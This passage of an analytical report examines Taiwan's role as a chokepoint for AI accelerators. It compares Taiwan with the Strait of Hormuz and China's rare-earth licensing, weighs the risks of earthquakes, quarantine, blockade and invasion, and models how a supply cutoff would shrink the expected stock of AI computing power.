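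The popular comparison between the two straits is therefore misleading. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimates that the Taiwan Strait carried more than $2.4 trillion in goods in 2024, according to Huxiu's *CSIS研究显示南海八大贸易咽喉中马六甲海峡和台湾海峡最为关键* (2026). But $1.3 trillion of that was China's own trade, including 58% of its seaborne imports. An Iranian-style campaign against ships in the strait would put this trade at risk without directly stopping the cargo planes that carry accelerators.

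China would instead have to close Taiwan's airspace, damage the factories or cut off what they need to operate. Fuel and many materials arrive by sea, so attacks on shipping could still stop chip production indirectly. In *Asymmetric Spending*, Hanacek and Richards draw on Hormuz to argue that ships would stay away from Taiwan once their owners, insurers or crews decided the journey was no longer worth the risk, and that an attacker would not need to sink many to persuade them.

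The Strait of Hormuz has no machinery to rebuild, so if the fighting stopped and the water was free of mines, tankers could sail through the same day. Experience in 2026 suggests that shippers would take longer to return.

Fabs can recover quickly from a brief stoppage. After a strong earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within 10 hours. Recovering from physical damage takes far longer. In March 2021 a fire burned about 600 square metres of a clean room at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan, that makes chips for cars. Renesas restarted production in about four weeks but needed just over three months to return to full capacity. The fire covered only about 5% of the clean room, and the fab used much older technology than TSMC's best. A missile strike on a leading-edge fab could destroy EUV machines that ASML would take a long time to replace. Even if the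 building survived, a fab that had lost all its unfinished wafers would need five to seven months after restarting to produce finished accelerators.

The closest parallel in the Gulf to a bombed fab is the damage to Ras Laffan, the industrial complex where Qatar turns natural gas into LNG. Iranian missiles hit it in March, and the chief executive of QatarEnergy, the state energy company, said the attacks had disabled 17% of the country's LNG export capacity for three to five years. Reopening the strait will not restore that capacity. An invasion or bombing of Taiwan would cause the same problem, whereas a blockade that left the fabs intact would be more like the closure of Hormuz.

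### How the Gulf war reached Taiwan's fabs

Taiwan's chip production also relied partly on gas shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. Before the war, Taiwan bought about a third of its LNG from Qatar and generated nearly half of its electricity from gas. TSMC uses roughly a tenth of the island's electricity. QatarEnergy halted LNG production on 2 March, after Iranian drones attacked its plants, and its ships could not safely use the strait anyway.

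Taiwan replaced the missing cargoes by buying LNG from other countries, including the United States and Australia. It had to compete with other Asian buyers that had lost Qatari gas, but it could pay, and tankers could still reach its ports.

Qatar's gas plants also separate out helium, and before the war they supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chipmakers pass it behind wafers to carry heat away during etching, because few other gases conduct heat as well without reacting with anything. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Companies ship helium as an extremely cold liquid that begins to boil off after about six or seven weeks in its container, so they cannot easily build large reserves. In the spring TSMC said it had helium in stock and several suppliers, and did not expect a significant effect on production. South Korea's memory makers were more exposed, because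 the country had bought about two-thirds of its helium from Qatar.

Chip output in Taiwan does not seem to have fallen. TSMC made a record profit in the third quarter, and its managers blamed the year's shortage on a lack of fab capacity. The war probably raised TSMC's energy and material costs, but these are small compared with the price of an advanced chip, so the company had good reason to pay them and keep producing.

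This is encouraging evidence that Taiwan can cope when a distant supplier fails, but much weaker evidence that it could cope with a blockade, because it relied on imports from elsewhere and its own gas reserves are small. The episode also supports a point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions*, that a threat to one hub can spread through global supply chains and cost far more than the value of the trade directly affected. A war about Iran briefly became a risk to AI chips because two unrelated industries depended on the same gas plants in Qatar.

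### China's rare-earth licences

In 2025 China closed a chokepoint, the supply of rare earths, without using force. Several of these 17 metals go into the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and aircraft. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials could cut exports just by processing applications slowly. By May, China's magnet exports had dropped by about three-quarters from a year earlier. Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. Shipments recovered over the summer after American and Chinese negotiators reached a truce.

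On 9 October China went further and said it would require licences for five more rare earths and for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making chips at 14 nm or below. The design closely resembled that of the American foreign direct product rule. Three weeks later Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

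Fishman regards rare earths as a clearer case of a chokepoint than Hormuz, because withholding them costs China so little. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that a 30% disruption to American supplies of just one of these metals, neodymium, would reduce US economic output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. Any damage seen in 2025 was far smaller, when the restrictions were short and manufacturers had some magnets in stock, but China still stood to lose much less than its target.

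Restricting supply through licences has practical advantages over doing so with missiles. A government can favour some buyers, adjust the pressure from week to week and restore supplies as part of a deal. Iran also tried to be selective, but it had to keep attacking ships, and its permission did little to reassure shipowners who feared a stray drone or an American patrol.

Washington can restrict the supply of Taiwan's chips through export licences, much as China does with rare earths. Beijing would have to use or threaten force, which is harder than licensing to aim at particular customers and harder to reverse.

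Using a chokepoint also gives its victims a reason to find a way around it, though this can take years. A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to reach production, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that the United States could break China's hold on rare earths in two years. In an IEA scenario where shipping through Hormuz remains risky, the amount of oil that has to pass through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035. TSMC's customers have begun to make similar preparations by booking capacity in Arizona, but the disruption they are guarding against has not happened yet.

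### How Fishman ranks chokepoints

In his essay, Fishman says a chokepoint exists only if one country, or a group of close allies, dominates the market and buyers have no short-term substitute. The country in control must also be able to hurt its target much more than it hurts itself. Chinese medical masks failed the substitution test in 2020 because American factories quadrupled their N95 output within a year.

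Fishman ranked the most important chokepoints in an interview with Foreign Policy magazine in August 2026. According to a summary by the Taiwanese blogger 索倫 (2026), *全球戰略五大咽喉點的武器化*, he distinguishes geographic chokepoints such as straits, financial ones such as the dollar payment system, and supply-chain ones such as advanced chips. His top five include all three types.

| Rank | Chokepoint | Main reasons |
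|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dollar | It features in about 90% of foreign-exchange trades, and banks enforce US sanctions themselves |
| 2 | The advanced chip supply chain | American design, Dutch machines and Taiwanese fabs are all indispensable |
| 3 | China's rare earths and magnets | They earn China little but are very costly for others to lose |
| 4 | The Strait of Hormuz | A few attacks can cause a global shock, but closing it takes force and foreign navies resist |
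| 5 | Cloud services | American companies dominate, though Washington has not yet used this power on a large scale |

Fishman warned that geographic and economic chokepoints are hard to measure on one scale. The ranking makes most sense as a comparison of how useful each would be as a weapon. Governments can use the dollar, chips and rare earths as weapons by issuing orders to companies, while using Hormuz that way requires military action.

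Chips rank second on the list largely because the United States and its partners can deny them to an opponent while continuing to buy them, so the ranking does not prove that losing Taiwan would be worse than losing Hormuz. By Fishman's tests, Washington can use Taiwan's fabs as a chokepoint, but Beijing can only disrupt them because China does not dominate the chip market.

An attack is still possible. Fishman thinks American officials misjudged Iran before the war because the expected harm to Iran's own exports gave them a false sense of security. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *When The Global Economy Becomes a ‘Weapon’*, he warns that Iran's example could make "militarized economic warfare" normal at other geographic chokepoints.

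## Ways the supply could be interrupted

Anything from a brief earthquake to a war could stop Taiwan's chip shipments. The table lists four kinds of interruption, from mildest to most severe. The last two columns are rough estimates based on past accidents and war games, because nobody has ever blockaded or invaded a country with leading-edge fabs.

| Interruption | What stops first | When chip output falls | Recovery once it ends |
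|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake or power failure | Machines | At once | Days to about two months |
| Quarantine | Whatever cargo China chooses to hold back | Perhaps never; within weeks if China holds back fuel | Days, if the fabs kept their power |
| Blockade | Exports, if it covers aircraft, then electricity | After roughly three to nine weeks if no fuel gets through | Weeks to months |
| Invasion | Flights, staff and power, almost together | Within hours or days | Months without damage, years with it |

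The damage from a stoppage depends on how long the fab is idle and whether its unfinished wafers survive. Each wafer takes months to make, so a fab always holds many unfinished ones. If it stops for a week and keeps them, customers get their chips a week late. If it has to scrap them all, it will deliver nothing for three to five months after it restarts.

### Earthquakes and power failures

Lithography machines line up patterns to within a few nanometres, and a moderate earthquake can knock them out of adjustment. Shaking also breaks the quartz tubes in furnaces and cracks wafers. A power failure ruins wafers by interrupting chemical steps that need exact timing and by stopping the pumps and filters that keep the air clean.

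The table includes one case from Texas because it shows what a long power cut does to a modern fab.

| Event | Wafers affected | Return to near-normal output |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999, magnitude 7.3, central Taiwan | Tens of thousands lost | About two weeks |
| February 2016, magnitude 6.6, southern Taiwan | About 120,000 delayed | Most machines in two or three days; some deliveries up to 50 days late |
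| February 2021, winter storm, Samsung's fab in Austin | About 71,000 lost or damaged | About six weeks |
| April 2024, magnitude 7.2, off eastern Taiwan | Some scrapped; TSMC gave no number | Three days |
| January 2025, magnitude 6.4, southern Taiwan | Press estimates from 10,000 to more than 30,000 | Days for most production |

The centre of the 1999 earthquake was about 100 km from Hsinchu, and the six-day power cut did more harm to production than the shaking. In the 2024 earthquake, the fabs kept their power, and TSMC found no damage to its EUV machines.

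An earthquake's distance from the fabs matters more than its magnitude. The January 2025 earthquake was much weaker than the one in April 2024, but it struck close to Tainan, where TSMC makes its 3 nm chips. TSMC estimated its losses after insurance at NT$5.3 billion (about $160 million), compared with NT$3 billion for the 2024 earthquake. A loss of 30,000 wafers would be less than a day of TSMC's total capacity, which is about 17 million wafers a year. But a fab needs spare capacity to make up lost wafers, and TSMC's 3 nm lines had none in 2026.

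### A customs quarantine

In a quarantine, Chinese officials would decide which ships or aircraft could reach Taiwan, and Beijing would describe this as ordinary law enforcement. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a 2024 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a quarantine as more feasible for China than a blockade or invasion, and more likely in the near term.

The study describes two versions. In the smaller one, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that require cargo ships and tankers to file declarations with Chinese authorities before they enter Taiwan. When the rules take effect 48 hours later, its coast guard starts boarding ships that have not complied, concentrating on one main port, and Beijing threatens the owners with fines and the loss of access to the Chinese market. If most companies obey, China begins to withdraw after about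 a week but keeps a larger force in the area than before. In the larger version, companies need Chinese permission to enter Taiwan, and the operation continues for more than two weeks.

CSIS describes the aim of both versions as making companies and governments accept China's terms, which would support China's claim to rule Taiwan. Neither is meant to seal off the island. Both cover only sea traffic, so they would not directly stop accelerators, which leave by air, but CSIS lists extending the inspections to aircraft as an option for China.

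Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, thinks a quarantine would probably include aircraft. In The Wire China's *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026), he describes a scenario that works roughly as follows:

1. Beijing declares that its existing customs law applies to Taiwan, so anyone travelling to or from the island must clear customs in a mainland port. Airlines have to send their cargo and passenger lists before take-off.
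2. Carriers that refuse find it very hard to get insurance.
3. Most carriers therefore comply, and China has to intercept few of them.
4. Chips going out and chipmaking supplies coming in now need Chinese clearance.
5. The United States has to accept this or be the first to escalate.

China could then delay Nvidia's orders and let other cargo through while the fabs ran normally. That would give Beijing something close to the licensing power Washington already uses.

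The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes a similar hypothetical crisis in May 2027. Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around Taiwan, and aircraft bound for the island must first land at Xiamen, on the mainland. Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's customers and suppliers that their shipments are safe, and so are deliveries of coal and gas to the power plants that serve the fabs.

In *China's last best hope for conquering Taiwan has already failed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin argues that such plans would fail and that a quarantine has no legal basis. President Kennedy called the 1962 American operation to stop Soviet ships from reaching Cuba a quarantine because a declared blockade would have been an act of war. Quiggin thinks the operation worked only because the Soviet Union also wanted to avoid war and went along with it.

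Quiggin's legal argument does not refute Freymann's second and third steps. An insurer can decide that a voyage is too risky without accepting China's legal claim, and shipowners in the Gulf have avoided Hormuz without accepting Iran's claim.

A quarantine would be harder to enforce in the air than at sea. About five large cargo flights a week could carry all of Nvidia's accelerators, and the American or Taiwanese government could insure those flights or use military aircraft. To stop them, China would have to threaten to shoot them down, the kind of confrontation a quarantine is meant to avoid. It is unclear whether Washington would take the risk. In a CSIS survey, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that the United States would intervene militarily against a quarantine.

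China could also block fuel shipments to Taiwan while letting chip exports through. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, ran a tabletop exercise whose scenarios included a prolonged quarantine aimed at the island's energy supply, according to its report *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025). Fox News reported that the organisers warned Taiwan could lose half its electricity within weeks and would then have to choose between supplying hospitals and chipmakers.

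### What China has rehearsed

Chinese forces have practised many parts of a quarantine or blockade. In February 2024 the coast guard began regular patrols around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island a few kilometres from the mainland. That May, Chinese official media said the "Kinmen model" of inspections could extend to the entire Taiwan Strait, according to CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*.

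China's military exercises around Taiwan have become faster as well as larger. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Blockade* reports that Chinese forces took four days to encircle Taiwan in a 2022 drill, two days in 2023 and 24 hours in 2024. They met no resistance, so these times show how quickly China can move its ships into position but not whether it could keep them there. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Uses Legal Warfare to Support Maritime Blockade Against Taiwan* notes that two Joint Sword exercises and a large naval training operation in 2024 simulated aspects of a blockade. In December 2025, Chinese forces practised closing major ports in another exercise, Justice Mission 2025. Its firing zones disrupted travel for more than 100,000 airline passengers, according to Taiwan's aviation authority.

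China has come closest to imposing a real quarantine in June 2026. Japan and the Philippines had announced talks on their sea boundary, which Beijing saw as involving waters off Taiwan. On 6 June Chinese state media announced a "special maritime traffic law-enforcement operation" east of the island. The next day four Chinese government ships entered restricted waters off southern Taiwan, and Taiwan sent seven coast guard vessels to warn them off, as MarineLink's *Taiwan “Expels” Chinese Ships from Restricted Waters* (2026) reported.

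China ended the patrol on 10 June and said it had inspected 198 passing ships and corrected violations on three. It had also patrolled an area with undersea cables, according to MarineLink's *Taiwan Says Sovereignty Cannot be Violated* (2026). At about 50 ships a day, most inspections were probably radio or visual checks rather than boardings. Taiwan's coast guard said China had no jurisdiction there. Later in the month, AsiaOne's *Taiwan cheered by Western allies' alarm over Chinese Coast Guard activities* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had raised concerns about such activities. The operation does not seem to have delayed any chip shipments, but it set a precedent for Chinese inspections on the side of Taiwan that faces the open Pacific.

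### A military blockade

A blockade would use the armed forces to cut off traffic, and international law treats it as an act of war. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025), published by CSIS, is the most detailed public study of how one might unfold. The project included 26 war games set in 2028.

Each side had four levels of force:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coast guard and militia board ships without opening fire | Taiwan defends only the waters close to its coast |
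| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that interfere with shipping |
| 3 | Open attacks on merchant ships and their escorts | American forces join in, but only near Taiwan |
| 4 | Attacks on Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan | American strikes outside the blockade zone, including on mainland China |

In 21 of the games, the organisers fixed both sides' escalation levels and simulated 20 weeks. For each week, they worked out which ships were available, how many got through, and how the cargo they delivered affected Taiwan's electricity, industry and people. In the other five games, which covered three to five weeks each, outside experts played China, the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and could escalate as they wished.

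In wargames of a Chinese blockade, Taiwan could defeat one that relied only on the coast guard and militia. When China used submarines and mines and American forces stayed out of the fighting, Taiwan lost 40% of incoming ships, even with American weapons. When American forces joined, convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, but with heavy losses. With both sides at escalation level 2, the basic scenario killed about 2,300 people on the side of Taiwan and its partners and about 200 on China's. At level 4, it killed about 20,500 and 13,500, not counting deaths on land. Two of the five free-play games escalated into general war.

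Cancian concludes that a blockade would bring China significant losses and risks. Freymann also doubts that it would be Beijing's first choice, because it would endanger about a million foreigners in Taiwan and give the United States time to bring in forces.

#### How long the fuel would last

Taiwan imports about 97% of its energy. In every war game, its natural gas ran out after about 10 days. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil 20 weeks. Gas is hard to store because it has to stay extremely cold, and the special tankers that carry it are scarce. Oil lasts longest but generates very little of Taiwan's electricity. In a blockade, Taiwan could not safely bring in replacement cargoes as it did during the Gulf war.

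CSIS modelled how a total blockade, in which nothing gets in, would affect Taiwan's economy. Gas is gone by the third week, and electricity falls to 73% of its normal level. Chip production continues because chipmakers are given priority in the model, while most other manufacturing is cut in half. In the ninth week coal runs out too, electricity drops to 24% of normal, and chip production stops along with nearly all other manufacturing.

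The timing depends on preparation and on where the electricity comes from:

| Version of the total blockade | Chip output falls by about half | Nearly all production stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fuel stocks | No intermediate stage | Week 9 |
| Two more weeks of fuel and planned rationing | Week 12 | Week 18 |
| More gas and renewables, less coal, no nuclear power | Week 3 | Week 7 |

Since the model was built, Taiwan has moved towards the third version. The first version assumes that the island's last nuclear plant is still running, but Taiwan shut it down in May 2025. If fuel stocks were the same as in the study, chip output would therefore probably start to fall between the third and ninth weeks.

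Other estimates vary. Domino Theory cited an adviser to an opposition lawmaker who said Taiwan could not survive a month of total blockade, and an expert who thought its energy reserves would last at least 40 days. These figures are hard to compare because "lasting" can mean keeping industry running or only keeping essential services on.

Giving chipmakers priority would become harder to defend as power ran short. TSMC normally uses a tenth of Taiwan's electricity. If total generation fell to 73% of normal, the same amount of power would be about 14% of the supply. At 24% of normal, it would be more than 40%, while households went without power for half the day. In the model, chipmakers' electricity falls by 44% when total generation drops to 40% of normal, and by 92% when it drops to 20%.

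Besides the condition on fuel, the study assumes that finished chips can still leave by air and that aircraft can bring in the hazardous gases and chemicals that fabs need. Civilian planes would need special permission to carry some of these materials. If China closed the airspace, chip exports would stop on the first day, even though the fabs could keep running until materials or power ran out.

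Chip production could be interrupted even if American convoys fought their way through a blockade. In one war game where they did, the convoys lost more than 100 merchant ships, and Taiwan's electricity fell to 35% of its peacetime level before recovering, according to CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025). Under the model's rules, chipmakers would have lost at least about half of their electricity at the lowest point.

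A blockade that ended without damage would leave TSMC with its buildings, machines and staff. If engineers had enough warning to shut the machines down properly and could keep some power for the clean rooms, they might restart production within weeks. Samsung's fab in Austin needed about six weeks to recover from a sudden power cut of a few days, so months without power would probably mean months of repairs and testing. Attacks on the power grid, which China could carry out in the war games only at its highest level of force, would delay the restart further.

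### An invasion and the fate of captured fabs

An invasion would stop chip production in several ways at once. Airlines would cancel flights, foreign service engineers would leave, and many local workers would stay at home or join the defence. Hsinchu's fabs are about 10 km from the west coast, and missiles could cut power to the fabs without hitting them. Restarting production would take months even if the machines survived.

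Some American officials and analysts worry more about China capturing the fabs intact than about the fabs being destroyed. Freymann told The Wire China that capturing them would probably give China a commanding position in AI. To run the fabs near their present level, China would need working machines, most of the existing engineers, and a continuing supply of foreign parts and materials.

**Parts and materials.** Chipmaking machines come mainly from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and much of the most specialised photoresist, the light-sensitive film on the wafer, comes from Japan. Defective materials can also interrupt production. In early 2019 a bad batch of photoresist chemicals cost TSMC about $550 million in quarterly revenue. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) argues that China could not resume production after an invasion because it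 would be cut off from inputs that the United States and its allies control.

**Machines and software.** Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, write that lithography machines need constant attention and might not work properly for even a day without it. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that the manufacturer ASML can disable its EUV machines remotely, and that the Dutch government had used simulated invasions to assess the risk (Kumar 2026, *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*). The Bloomberg report relied on unnamed sources, and the public does not know how the switch works. Soldiers might block the signal if they cut a fab's outside connections quickly enough, but the machines would then have no updates or remote support.

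TSMC has taken precautions against theft at its fab in Nanjing, in mainland China. Kumar writes that the company keeps its most sensitive data in Taiwan and sends it to Nanjing only when needed, in a form that can be used only once. These precautions would not protect the data if China captured the servers in Taiwan, unless staff erased it first.

**Engineers.** China would also need the people whose experience keeps yields high. The United States has considered plans to evacuate chip engineers, according to Kumar. Yadav and Reason think an evacuation is unlikely, because its success would depend on correctly identifying the irreplaceable people and on their willingness to return if needed. Those who stayed could refuse to work, or damage equipment in ways that are hard to detect. (Deliberate destruction of the fabs is a separate idea, which some people have proposed as a way to deter an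 attack.)

These obstacles make it very unlikely that China could produce leading-edge chips soon after a violent invasion. It would have a better chance with TSMC's older processes, which do not need EUV. SMIC's engineers know the equipment for those processes well, and Chinese suppliers can provide more of the parts.

China would be much more likely to gain working fabs if Taiwan gave in without a war. The fabs would still have power, and most of the staff would probably go to work the next day. Collins and Erickson (2024), in *Annexation of Taiwan*, examine "coercive annexation", in which Beijing uses threats or limited force to take political control while keeping much of the island's industry intact. They compare this to Germany's occupation of the Czech lands in 1939, which gave it the Škoda Works, an arms manufacturer.

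Production would then depend on foreign governments. They could stop the supply of parts and materials, but that would also cut off their own companies from Taiwan's chips. McCallion assumes that they would impose an embargo. Yadav and Reason agree that sanctions would probably follow an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them effective, because they would be so costly for everyone. Governments would be even more tempted to make exceptions after a peaceful surrender. China could offer to keep supplying Nvidia and Apple as long as ASML's engineers kept visiting, and that offer would become harder to refuse the longer companies went without chips.

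### How likely each interruption is

Earthquakes are the only type of interruption with enough past cases for a simple estimate of how likely they are. Since September 1999, at least four have ruined wafers at TSMC or delayed large orders, which is about 0.15 a year. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about one in seven. None of the four stopped most production for more than about two weeks.

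For Chinese action, the best-known expert surveys mostly give rankings or ask about broader events:

- **Quarantine:** CSIS ranks it as the most likely of the three in the near term but does not give a probability.
- **Blockade:** Experts surveyed in 2023 for CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan* rated it slightly more likely than an invasion within five years. This too is a ranking.
- **Invasion:** The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2026 judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. Cancian calls war with China unlikely but not impossible.
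- **Any severe crisis:** In December 2025 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations gave about an even chance that Chinese pressure would cause a severe crisis over Taiwan in 2026, involving the United States and other countries. Such a crisis need not interrupt any chip shipments.

Prediction markets give exact probabilities, but usually for whether China will invade by a certain date. A quarantine would not count as an invasion, even if it stopped every accelerator from leaving Taiwan.

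Collins and Erickson are much more pessimistic than the intelligence agencies. In 2024 they wrote that Beijing would "likely attempt annexation of Taiwan before this decade is out" unless the United States invested heavily in deterrence. If "likely" means more than 50% over six years, and the risk is the same each year, the annual risk is at least about 11% (1 − 0.5^(1/6) ≈ 0.11). At that rate, the chance of two years passing without an attempt is about 79%, so the absence of one to date is only weak evidence against their forecast.

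## How a loss of chips would reduce computing power over time

If chip shipments from Taiwan stopped, accelerators already in service elsewhere would keep working as long as they had electricity, cooling and occasional repairs. Computing power would therefore stop growing first and decline only later, as chips wore out.

The compute stock is all the accelerators in service, and the compute flow is what new chips add in a given period. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, triple the total a year earlier. The unit measures a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

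In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 the rate was about six times a year. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales began.

If sales grow 2.5-fold each year for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, and the latest year's sales make up 60% of it (1 − 1/2.5). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a similar growth rate for total capacity, 2.6-fold in a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the stock would reach about 50 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. That implies sales of 30 million during the year, which is consistent with the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia alone.

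Most of the world's AI computing power is therefore very new. At the end of 2025, two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, already provided roughly 40% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

### From wafer to running server

Computing power would keep growing for a while after a cutoff, because accelerators take months to go from the fab into use. How many more would arrive would depend on where they were in the supply chain at the time and which parts of that chain had stopped.

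| Where the chip is at the cutoff | Time until it is running | Arrives if only the fabs stop? | Arrives if nothing can leave Taiwan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an unfinished wafer | Up to seven months, plus installation | No | No |
| On a finished wafer or in packaging | About 10 weeks or less, plus installation | Yes | No |
| In a server plant | Weeks, plus installation | Yes | Only from plants abroad |
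| In transit or in a warehouse abroad | Weeks, plus installation | Yes | Yes |
| At the data centre | From a few weeks to three months | Yes | Yes |

The first row covers many wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC finished about 400,000 wafers at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025. If each took four months to make, the fabs held more than 500,000 unfinished wafers at any time, although most were for phones and computers.

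According to its accounts, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at cost. About $3.8 billion of this was raw materials, including memory, and the rest was split evenly between unfinished and finished products. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. If so, a blockade would have trapped most of the unfinished chips in Taiwan.

The finished products included about 700,000 H200s, which cost about $3,480 each to make and were probably intended for Chinese customers. Subtracting their cost and a share for Nvidia's other businesses leaves roughly $4.8 billion for Blackwells. If a Blackwell costs twice as much to make as an H200, that is about 700,000 Blackwells, or six weeks of Nvidia's expected output in 2026, so finished inventory could cover only a short interruption.

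Customers hold a larger reserve of chips they have bought but not yet switched on. By the end of 2025, 20 million H100 equivalents had been sold. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. If deliveries had stopped then, running capacity could still have grown by 25% to 67%.

The lower figure is more likely today. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Few chips should be waiting for electricity either, since chips rather than power have been the bottleneck in 2026. Some chips that count as sold may also still be in Taiwan, because Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers to a server maker.

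### The arithmetic of a halt

Suppose that the stock would have grown by a factor G each year. If it is S on the day supply stops, it would have reached S × Gᵗ after t years. With no new chips and no retirements, it stays at S. The stock as a share of what it would have been is therefore

S / (S × Gᵗ) = 1 / Gᵗ

The table uses G = 2.5 and sets the stock at the cutoff to 100.

| Time since the cutoff | Stock without a halt | Stock with a halt | Share of the expected stock |
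|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 158 | 100 | 63% |
| One year | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Two years | 625 | 100 | 16% |
| Three years | 1,563 | 100 | 6% |

The last column compares developers' computing power with what they had expected to have, not with what they had on the day of the cutoff. After a year, they would have 40% of the expected amount, but no less than when the cutoff began. If they had 50 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, they would still have 50 million at the end of 2027, instead of the expected 125 million.

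Epoch AI warns that most of its sales estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error in the estimated size of the stock would change the number of missing chips but not the percentages, which depend only on the growth rate.

These percentages count accelerators from the day they are delivered. If installation takes three months, the halt would affect running capacity three months later, and that capacity would be about 50% of the expected level after one year and 20% after two.

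The next table changes one assumption at a time. It again counts delivered chips, and both columns show the stock as a share of what it would have been without a halt.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Complete halt, as above | 40% | 16% |
| 10% of expected supply continues | 46% | 24% |
| 10% of chips retire each year | 36% | 13% |
| The stock would have grown only 2 times a year | 50% | 25% |
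| The stock would have grown 3.3 times a year | 30% | 9% |
| Sales would have stayed at their level on the day of the cutoff | 52% | 35% |
| Three-month halt, then output returns to its expected path | 90% | 96% |
| Three-month halt, then growth resumes from the old level | 80% | 80% |
| Three-month halt that also ruins all unfinished wafers, then output returns to its expected path | 60% | 84% |

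The length of the halt matters far more than anything else. If the stock of computing power would normally grow 2.5-fold a year, a three-month halt would leave a stock of 100 units about 26 units short (2.5^0.25 ≈ 1.26). If TSMC then returned to the output it would otherwise have reached, those 26 units would become a shrinking share of a growing total. TSMC could do that only if it had kept installing new machines during the crisis. If its expansion also slipped by three months, the stock would stay three months behind, at about 80% of the expected level.

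If the halt also ruined all unfinished wafers, replacements would take about six months to finish, so the table uses a gap of nine months without new chips for this case. The lost wafers would account for more of that gap than the halt itself.

**Expected growth** has the next largest effect, and it is uncertain because a halt would prevent that growth from happening. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Using that rate instead of the newer figure of 2.5 would make the estimated loss much greater.

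Growth of 2.5 times a year would also be hard to sustain. Epoch AI calculates that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Buyers would therefore have to spend nearly twice as much every year (2.5/1.3 ≈ 1.9), and total investment in AI chips and data centres was already approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. If investors became unwilling to fund such increases, some of the growth in the model would not happen even if Taiwan remained at peace. The estimate of 40% after one year is more reliable than the 16% after two, because it requires the trend to last only one more year.

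The result also depends on which kind of computing capacity is measured. Total capacity grew 2.6 times, but Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6 times in the same year. At that rate, a one-year halt would leave 22% of the expected capacity for agents.

If a tenth of normal chip supply survived, it would make little difference in the first year but more over time. After three years, the stock of computing power would be at 16% of its expected level, compared with 6% if no supply survived. In the very long run, it would settle at 10%, the same as the surviving share of supply.

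This assumes that factories elsewhere expand fast enough to keep supplying a tenth of what world output would have been without the cutoff, an amount that grows 2.5-fold each year. If they supplied only a tenth of output at the time of the cutoff, computing power would be 44% of its no-cutoff level after one year and 19% after two. Even a tenth would be optimistic for a cutoff at the start of 2027, because factories outside Taiwan could at first finish almost none of the main accelerator models. Huawei would supply some chips, but its expected output in 2026 is only about 3% of the world total.

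Chip retirements hardly change the comparison with expected growth, but they determine whether the amount of computing power in use falls. At a retirement rate of 10% a year and with no new chips, a stock of 100 would drop to 90 after one year and 81 after two. New chips would be arriving at a rate of about 92 units a year at the time of the cutoff, so a tenth of that supply would replace nearly all the chips that retired.

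### How long accelerators last

Estimates of an accelerator's life range from less than two years to almost ten. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up how long a chip works, how long it earns money and how long it is good enough to train the best models.

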